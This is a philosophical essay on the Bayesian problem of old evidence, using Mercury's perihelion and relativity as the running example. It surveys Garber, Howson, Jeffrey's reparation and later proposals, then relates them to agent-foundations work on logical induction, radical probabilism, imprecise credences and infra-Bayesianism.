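Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, argues that answers like Garber's can't solve the problem. Physicists have said since 1915 that Mercury's motion strongly confirmed relativity, and Einstein himself called it an important confirmation. On Garber's account they were all wrong, because what confirmed relativity was the discovery that it implied Mercury's motion. Howson thinks Garber confused the cause of Einstein's greater confidence with the evidence for his theory. A drug might also have made Einstein more confident, but it wouldn't have been evidence for relativity. Howson also finds it bizarre that a statement of logical implication, which is in effect a statement of arithmetic,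 should confirm a theory in physics.

The comparison with a drug seems unfair, because a proof, unlike a drug, gives a reason for confidence. The derivation supports relativity only because E is already part of the background knowledge. If astronomers had believed the anomaly to be zero, the same derivation would have counted against relativity. Still, Howson is right that the physicists' way of talking needs an explanation, and Garber's account of the discovery doesn't supply one.

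Howson's own explanation uses objective Bayesianism, in which p(A given B) measures how plausible B makes A, whatever anyone happens to know or believe. Relative to background information that leaves out E,

odds(H given E) = odds(H) × p(E given H) / p(E given not-H).

Relativity implies the anomaly to within measurement error, so p(E given H) is 1. Howson replaces "not-H" with classical gravitational theory, the only serious rival, on which the observed figure was extremely improbable. If we set that probability at one in a million, for illustration, odds of 1,000 to 1 against relativity become 1,000 to 1 in its favour. The calculation is unaffected by the fact that astronomers had known the figure for decades.

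The starting odds still matter. In a variant of one of Howson's examples, E is the exact sequence of heads and tails in 100 tosses of a coin, and the hypothesis is "E, and most of the moon is made of green cheese". E is certain if the hypothesis is true and extremely improbable if the coin is merely fair, yet observing E would not lead anyone to believe that the moon is mostly cheese. Howson thinks relativity's starting odds only had to be non-negligible, and that they were, given the theory's simplicity and the opinion of leading physicists.

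The calculation is less secure than it appears. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) mention two classical explanations of the anomaly, an unseen planet called Vulcan and a ring of matter around the Sun, but say neither was a serious competitor by 1915. Even so, a physicist who gave such explanations a combined probability of 0.1, assuming relativity was false, could have a ratio as low as 10, rather than the million obtained from the invented figure.

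Howson's account also can't describe what happened to Einstein in November 1915, because its ideal reasoner knows every implication from the start and has nothing to discover. Howson says this idealisation is no worse than that of deductive logic, which nobody weakens just because people can't recognise every valid argument. Yet he grants that Garber raised a problem for all Bayesians, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements such as the unproved Riemann hypothesis. The two accounts are less opposed than Howson suggests, since his explains why Mercury's orbit is evidence for relativity and Garber's explains why Einstein became more confident when he did.

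Two works from 2025 go further and argue that there is no real problem. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* compares the Mercury case to a medical test. A doctor who has seen a positive result still uses the test's false-positive rate of 5%, rather than raising it to 100%, and may conclude that the patient has only a 17% chance of having the disease. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* takes the same side in discussing whether our own existence can be evidence, and cites the example that our existence counts against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life a million years ago.

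These examples show convincingly how scientists reason. But the doctor's present credence that this patient tested positive is 1, not the 5% used in the example. The examples therefore support Howson's view that evidence depends on something other than present credences. Climenhaga (2023) draws this conclusion explicitly in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*. Jeffrey could hardly accept it, given his view of what credences are for.

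### What would you have believed without E?

Howson defended the "if you hadn't known it" reply, now called the counterfactual approach, for decades before giving it up. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, wrote to ask him whether he had really changed his mind, and reports in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) that he had. He had come to think the approach incoherent because, on the subjective theory, your probabilities must match your actual beliefs, and you already believe E.

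Even if we allow the question, it may have no definite answer. Eells points out that without E, perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory, and that in some cases knowing E may have saved the person's life, so without it they would have no beliefs. In the Mercury case, van Fraassen asks how physicists could have failed to know about the anomaly. Nineteenth-century science would have had to be very different, and we can't say what its scientists would have made of Einstein's theory.

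Deleting E from a list of beliefs doesn't work either. Charles Chihara noted that anyone certain of E is also certain of "E or Q" for every Q, and deleting E leaves open what credence each of these disjunctions should now have. People also hold some beliefs only because of E, even though they don't follow from it, such as beliefs about the results of experiments they did to check E. *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025) still counts specifying the background and the credences among the approach's main difficulties. Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (2021) starts instead from the idea that a person's beliefs come in separate fragments, which need not all be in use at once.

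### Jeffrey's second answer: reparation

When Jeffrey reprinted his essay in 1992, he added a postscript, dated 1991, with a different method. Jeffrey (1995) expanded it in *Probability reparation* and credited discussions with Lyle Zynda. The new method represents the discovery that H implies E by a change in the probabilities of H and E themselves, without using the sentence "H ⊢ E".

You begin with a starting function that takes account of neither E nor the implication. It is a reconstruction and not your present credence function, on which E is already certain. Call its probabilities

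- a for "H and E",
- b for "H and not-E",
- c for "not-H and E",
- d for "neither".

The logical update represents the discovery that H implies E. "H and not-E" is now impossible, so its probability b moves to "H and E", which becomes a + b. The probability of H stays the same, and so does everything under not-H. Good had earlier described learning an implication in much this way, as raising p(E given H) to 1. The empirical update is ordinary conditioning on E. In an invented example:

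| | H and E | H and not-E | not-H and E | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting function | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Empirical update only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Logical update only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both updates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Before the derivation, your credence in H is 0.2, from the row with only the empirical update. After you find the implication, you go back to the starting function and apply both updates, which gives 0.5. In general, the credence in H goes from a/(a + c) to (a + b)/(a + b + c). It rises exactly when b and c are both positive, which means you started out thinking that H could be true without E, and E without H.

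H's gain depends on how the logical update works. If you had simply conditioned on "not both H and not-E", the probability b would have been shared among all three remaining cases. Conditioning on E would then have given a/(a + c) again, and H would have gained nothing. Reparation therefore assumes that finding the implication doesn't by itself change the credence in H. That assumption would be wrong for the acupuncture theory. The method also needs a probability function that doesn't already take E as known, so it shares much of the difficulty of the counterfactual approach, although nobody has to claim that the function describes what a person would have believed.

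Wagner's *Old Evidence and New Explanation* (1997) extended the method to cases where E is very probable but not certain, and H makes E more likely without implying it. *Old Evidence and New Explanation III* puts the extension in terms of Bayes factors, which measure how much an experience multiplies the odds. In the example, suppose observation raised your credence in E from 0.25 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds on E by 27, and you then discover that H gives E a probability of 0.8, up from 0.25. If you change the starting function accordingly and multiply the odds on E by the same 27, your credence in H is about 0.42. Without the discovery, it would have stayed at 0.2.

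Wagner also claims that no method of Garber's type can reproduce the results of this generalised reparation. If so, the two methods really are different, but that doesn't show which results are right. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) uses another theory of updating and rejects both Jeffrey's results and Wagner's.

In a review of Jeffrey's last book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Branden Fitelson questioned whether the extra machinery is needed, because Jeffrey's usual reasons for going beyond ordinary conditioning don't seem to apply here. E is certain, there is no reason to think the implication is uncertain, and Garber has provided a sentence for it. Fitelson added that if E were uncertain, it could still support H in the ordinary way, so the problem of old evidence would not arise.

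That last step is too quick. By the formula in the previous section, conditioning on a nearly certain E can change the credence in H only slightly, so the problem remains for evidence that is almost certain. Wagner's extension is useful for such evidence. Once the starting function is fixed, reparation also determines how much H gains, while Garber's table requires a separate judgment about how H and H ⊢ E are related. But for Mercury, where E is taken as certain, Fitelson's preference for the simpler method is reasonable.

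### Later attempts to replace Jeffrey's condition

Stephan Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) kept Garber's conditioning and changed what the scientist learns. Let X be the proposition that H adequately explains E, and Y that H's best competitor does. As Eva and Hartmann report, they assume that p(E) = 1 and that

1. H is more probable if only H explains E than if neither does;
2. H is more probable if only H explains E than if only the competitor does;
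3. H is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does;
4. H is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

Learning X therefore raises the probability of H. This does not require that H imply E, or that a theory with more consequences be at least as credible.

Eva and Hartmann found that the four assumptions allow your credence in H to fall when you learn that only H explains E. Suppose the probability of H is 0.9 if both H and its competitor explain E, 0.5 if only H does, 0.1 if only the competitor does, and 0.2 if neither does. If you are 70% sure that both explain E and give 10% to each of the other cases, your credence in H is 0.71. Learning X raises it to 0.85, but learning that H alone explains E lowers it to 0.5, which makes no sense on the intended reading. Eva and Hartmann rule this out by making H equally probable in the "both" and "neither" cases.

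They prefer a simpler model, however, with a single proposition A, that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. They assume that H is more probable given A than given not-A, and use Jeffrey conditioning to update the probability of H as the scientist becomes more confident in A. This fits the history well, since physicists cared that nothing else explained Mercury's orbit. But the assumption is equivalent to saying that A supports H, so they assume the claim in a more believable case rather than derive it from anything weaker.

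Sprenger replaced Jeffrey's condition in another way. He uses the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know the full record of observations. Writing R for H ⊢ E, he assumes:

1. p(E given H and R) = 1.
2. If H is false, R makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0. If Steven's ski trip is off, hearing that he would have bought a jacket for it tells you nothing about whether he'll buy one.
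3. p(E given H and not-R) is less than the odds on R given H divided by the odds on R given not-H.

He then proves that p(H given E and R) is greater than p(H given E). In the simplest case, R is irrelevant to H, and the ratio in the third assumption is 1. Learning R then raises the probability of E given H to 1 but doesn't change the probability of E given not-H, which is the same pattern as in reparation.

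Eva and Hartmann object to the third assumption because E may be very likely for reasons that have nothing to do with H. I can be almost sure that it is sunny while sitting at my desk, though one doesn't explain the other. This is a problem only if R counts against H. Otherwise the ratio is at least 1, and the assumption holds as long as E is not certain.

David Kinney's *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017) argues that when a hypothesis H explains evidence E without implying it, both repairs are "either unsound or under-motivated", depending on the kind of explanation. This counts against the wider scope that Sprenger, and Hartmann and Fitelson, wanted, but it doesn't apply to cases like Mercury, where the theory implies the fact.

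Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, raises a more basic objection. Einstein knew about Mercury in 1915, so the task is to explain how the discovery raised his actual credence. A theorem about an imagined scientist who doesn't know E seems to solve a different problem.

Pregel considers the reply that Einstein's credences might simply be those of the imagined scientist after conditioning on E. He answers that R would then have no effect, because for actual credences p(H given R) = p(H). But he derived that equation for an ideal reasoner who is already certain of R, and Sprenger's scientist is not. Without the equation, the reply works. If Einstein's credences had this form, then by Sprenger's theorem, learning R raised his credence in H. Pregel's other challenge remains, which is to specify the imagined scientist's credences. Neither Sprenger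 nor Jeffrey gives a general way to do this for evidence as closely connected to the rest of physics as Mercury's orbit.

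## What do these ideas contribute to the study of idealised reasoners?

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Researchers pursue it largely in the hope of understanding advanced AI. A reasoner with limited computation cannot be logically omniscient, because working out what follows from its beliefs takes time, and no program can sort every sentence of a theory as rich as arithmetic into theorems and non-theorems.

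### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) seem to have taken a problem from Jeffrey and Garber, but not a method. *Logical Induction* gives a general method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and it cites Jeffrey's essay, along with Glymour and Garber, only for the problem of old evidence and the logical omniscience behind it. They list making good use of old evidence last among seventeen things they would want from a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of the others, that it be computable and that nobody can exploit it with bets in practice. They credit the second to Ramsey and de Finetti, and also to Hacking and Eells, who had asked for weaker betting standards.

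Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. At a price of 0.5, anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem-prover produces a growing list of results. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a rule for how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including today's. Only efficiently computable traders are allowed, meaning their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

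Many of a trader's shares will concern sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the trader's holdings in every state of the world that is still open. A state is any assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is open if it agrees with the results published so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and open states, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

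These states are much like Garber's, in which "H implies E" can be false until someone learns that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues credit this part of their framework to other authors, so they probably did not take it from Garber.

If the prover has published a theorem but its price never rises above 0.9, a trader who buys one share a day gains at least 10 cents a day at no risk, so the market is not a logical inductor. Now suppose there is a list of theorems, one for each day, that are easy to write down but slow to prove. A trader can buy a share of the day's sentence whenever its price is below 0.9, then wait for the proof before buying again. It never risks more than a dollar, and it gains at least 10 cents with each proof. If the price were below 0.9 on infinitely many of those days, its gains would have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such sentences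 highly on the day they come up, long before they are proved.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm combines the strategies of more and more traders, then looks for prices at which the combination can make almost no money. A sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents" could make such prices impossible to find. A trader could profit at any price by buying the sentence below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it otherwise, when it is false. They therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

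These guarantees hold only in the long run, and in general nobody can compute how long that takes. Suppose you could compute a deadline by which the price of any provable sentence must be within a given distance of 1. The price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below 1, so it would miss the deadline for some small enough distance. You could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, which is impossible.

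### Old evidence, and Good's evolving probability

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in "a weak sense". Logical inductors get better over time at recognising patterns in data they have already seen, and they use those patterns in later predictions. The researchers say a strong solution would have to explain how an algorithm can generate new scientific theories. Their own algorithm goes through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns, which they call brute force.

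This goes beyond Glymour's question, which arises for someone who already has the theory. Garber's answer to that question does not explain how Einstein found his field equations. We can also test logical induction against Glymour's narrower question, using Garber's objections to an earlier model of logical learning.

In I. J. Good's idea of evolving probability, when you learn that H implies E, you set p(E given H) = 1 and then make your other credences as coherent as your knowledge of logic allows. Coherence becomes a goal to approach rather than a constant requirement. Garber objected that the theorems of probability would then apply only at the end of inquiry, and he also had three more specific objections. Logical induction partly answers the first objection, since it has the same goal but comes with theorems about how prices behave before coherence is reached.

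One objection is that the model doesn't determine how the probability of H changes. Suppose p(H) = 0.4 and p(H and E) = 0.3. Once you know that H implies E, the two must be equal, but you could lower p(H) to 0.3, raise p(H and E) to 0.4, or move both to 0.5. This objection also applies to the logical induction criterion. Changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor, so the criterion allows any prices for November 1915. The logical induction algorithm produces definite prices, but they depend on the arbitrary order in which it lists the traders.

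Garber also objected that people would learn facts by conditioning and theorems in some other way. He thought not knowing the least prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has. Logical induction can avoid this asymmetry. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the published list could include webcam readings as well as theorems, and the same trading would then set the prices of both. They left the details to later work.

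The objection Garber took most seriously is that evolving probability has no effect when E is old evidence. If p(E) = 1, then p(E given H) is already 1, and discovering that H implies E changes nothing. This objection does not apply to a logical inductor, because the price of H can move for other reasons. One trader might buy shares in any theory that has just turned out to imply a surprising known fact, which could raise the price of H on the day of the derivation. Whether that trader makes money depends on how such theories fare later. Logical induction therefore allows for Einstein's rise in confidence but, like Garber's own model, does not show that it had to happen.

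### Demski's reading of Jeffrey

Jeffrey's other theme, learning when there is no sentence to condition on, entered agent foundations separately. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) treats logical induction as one way of working out the philosophy Jeffrey gave that name. His reading list includes two other papers by Jeffrey, but not the 1983 essay or anything by Garber or Glymour.

Demski argues against the doctrine that every rational change of belief is conditioning on something learned with certainty. Jeffrey conditioning gives up the certainty but keeps rigidity, the requirement that probabilities conditional on the evidence stay the same. Demski takes from Jeffrey the further idea that rigidity is also optional, and calls revisions that break it fluid. The usual betting argument for conditioning assumes a bookmaker who knows in advance how you will revise your credences. A known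 plan for revising them should therefore be rigid, but if you have no such plan, the bookmaker cannot set up the bets.

Demski thinks an ideal reasoner may not know how it will revise its beliefs because of logical uncertainty, since you often can't know what a calculation will lead you to believe until you have finished it. Jeffrey's examples come from human perception, and Demski admits that these alone would not have interested him much.

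Even when revision is fluid, your credence today must equal the credence you expect, on average, to have tomorrow. Suppose your credence in X is 0.5 but you expect it to average 0.6 tomorrow. A bookmaker buys from you, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if X is true. The bookmaker also sells you, for 60 cents, a second ticket whose payout tomorrow, in dollars, equals your credence in X at that time. Tomorrow, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back to you at a price equal to your new credence and uses the money to pay you for the second. You lose 10 cents whatever your new credence is.

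Demski also requires credences to settle eventually, which conditioning doesn't guarantee. Suppose you are sure that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and you think these equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. Heads and tails will draw level infinitely often, and each time the next toss will move your credence in the second hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3. A logical inductor's prices cannot keep swinging like this, because a trader could then buy low and sell high forever. The example is less damaging for someone who trusts their own hypotheses, since they are certain the coin is not fair.

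The order of revisions matters in Jeffrey conditioning, a known difficulty that Demski's practical advice addresses. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5, with probability 0.3 that both are true and 0.3 that neither is. Moving B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6 leaves B at about 0.615, while the opposite order leaves B at 0.6. Multiplying the odds on each by 3/2 instead leaves both at about 0.62 in either order. Demski recommends, as Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did, that people exchange these multipliers rather than their final credences.

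Much of the 1983 essay concerns learning that a theory implies a fact, which suggests that Jeffrey's view has some roots in worries about logical uncertainty, although Demski writes that it appears to have none. But in that essay Jeffrey kept logical uncertainty separate from his view and treated the logical discovery as something to condition on. He came closer to Demski's position with reparation, in which discovering that H implies E changes p(E given H) directly. This breaks rigidity for H, so it is a fluid revision in Demski's sense.

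### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Jeffrey's essay gives no rule for choosing when different probability functions in a probasition make different options best. Elga, who cites the essay as one source of the set-based view, argues that no acceptable rule exists, and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences.

He imagines someone offering you two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other. With bet A you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. With bet B you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know that both offers are coming and that you will learn nothing in between. Taking both bets brings in $5 for certain, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Nobody who maximises expected value with a precise credence would do so, because A is worth taking if the credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. But suppose your set gives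 H every probability from 0.1 to 0.8:

| Option | Expected value if p(H) = 0.1 | Expected value if p(H) = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| B only | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Some functions favour refusing A, and others favour refusing B. A rule that permits any choice that some function favours would let you refuse both. Levi's rule can have this result, which he accepted.

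A stricter rule would use the midpoint of the range, 0.45. A ticket worth $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you, and Elga sees little point in rejecting exact credences only to end up with exact prices. Elga later acknowledged an example of Moss's in which the midpoint rule leads to bets that nobody with precise credences would make. This could happen if you have no view at all about which of three horses will win. Each has a midpoint of 0.5, so you could pay 49 cents for a dollar ticket on each one, though only one can pay out.

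One might instead say that if you refuse A, you should plan to take B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, taking or refusing B has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had ever offered her A. He concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one case but not the other.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

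This rule seems to handle the two bets well if you look ahead. Judged separately, each bet has a negative worst case, so you would refuse both. But you know B is coming, and if you take A, you will want B because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and gain nothing. So you should take A and then B. Sally's case is no objection, because this reasoning doesn't require her to treat B differently after she has refused A. The rule also doesn't set a single price for the $100 ticket, since you would pay up to $10 for it but sell it only for $80 or more. Elga could still object that $10 and $80 are exact.

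Elga's argument still has supporters. In July 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum shared his paper and endorsed its conclusion. The contributor used it to dismiss a claim, which depends on imprecise credences, that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The worst-case rule is also the basis of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution for cases where the truth is not among the hypotheses the agent considers, which adamShimi's summary on the AI Alignment Forum calls the non-realizable case. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among those hypotheses. Demski argues that even an ideal agent can't meet this assumption if it is part of the world it is trying to predict. If two such agents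 play rock-paper-scissors, they can't both have a perfect model of the other.

A hypothesis expressed as a set of probability functions can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, it can specify that every second bit of a signal is 0 without constraining the other bits. The set then contains every environment that fits, including some too complicated for the agent to represent individually.

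The sets in infra-Bayesianism generalise credal sets, according to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, which traces the theory to imprecise probability in general. The theory thus resembles Jeffrey's, but no debt to him is documented. Jeffrey used a set because a person's preferences may not determine one probability function, whereas Kosoy and Appel use one because every function the agent could write down may be wrong.

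A version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem shows why they also update differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, you get $90. If it isn't, you are told only that it is not yellow, and you get $90 if you guess its colour correctly.

Before the draw, planning to say "black" is worth $60 whatever the mixture, because you win on all 60 black and yellow balls. If you plan to say "red", you win on the 30 red balls and any yellow ones, so the plan is worth only $30 if there are no yellow balls. The worst-case rule therefore favours "black".

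Now you hear that the ball is not yellow. If you condition each function separately, as Jeffrey did, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case "red" is worth $30 and "black" nothing, so you switch to "red". You have abandoned your plan because of news it already allowed for, and this lowers your guarantee, as judged before the draw, from $60 to $30. If you had foreseen this, you would have paid up to $30 not to hear the news.

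Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents the switch by keeping a record of the expected payoff, under each function, from the cases now ruled out. Suppose there are b black balls. The rule leaves the probabilities of red and black at 30/90 and b/90, rather than rescaling them to add up to 1, and adds the 60 − b dollars that you expected from yellow. "Black" is then worth b + (60 − b) = 60 dollars under every function. "Red" is worth 30 + (60 − b) = 90 − b dollars, which is only $30 when b = 60. So you still say "black". The full rule also rescales these values, but that doesn't affect the choice.

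This is what adamShimi means by saying the updates do not throw away useful information. Kosoy and Appel add that their framework leads naturally to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything.

The drawback is that beliefs and values are no longer separate. If yellow had paid nothing, you would say "red" under the same rule, although the ball, the news and the remaining prizes would be the same. Elga's point about Sally applies, because money you can no longer win is affecting your choice. Kosoy and Appel can answer that an agent who ignores that money gets a worse guarantee overall. Which answer is better depends on whether we judge rationality one choice at a time or by the whole policy, and the urn example doesn't settle that.

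Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction. It extends concepts from reinforcement learning, including regret, which measures how much worse an agent does than the best policy. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret for agents whose hypotheses give a set of possible outcome distributions for each decision, even when an adversary chooses from the set. There is a gap between the bounds, and the results do not address how much computation the agent would need.
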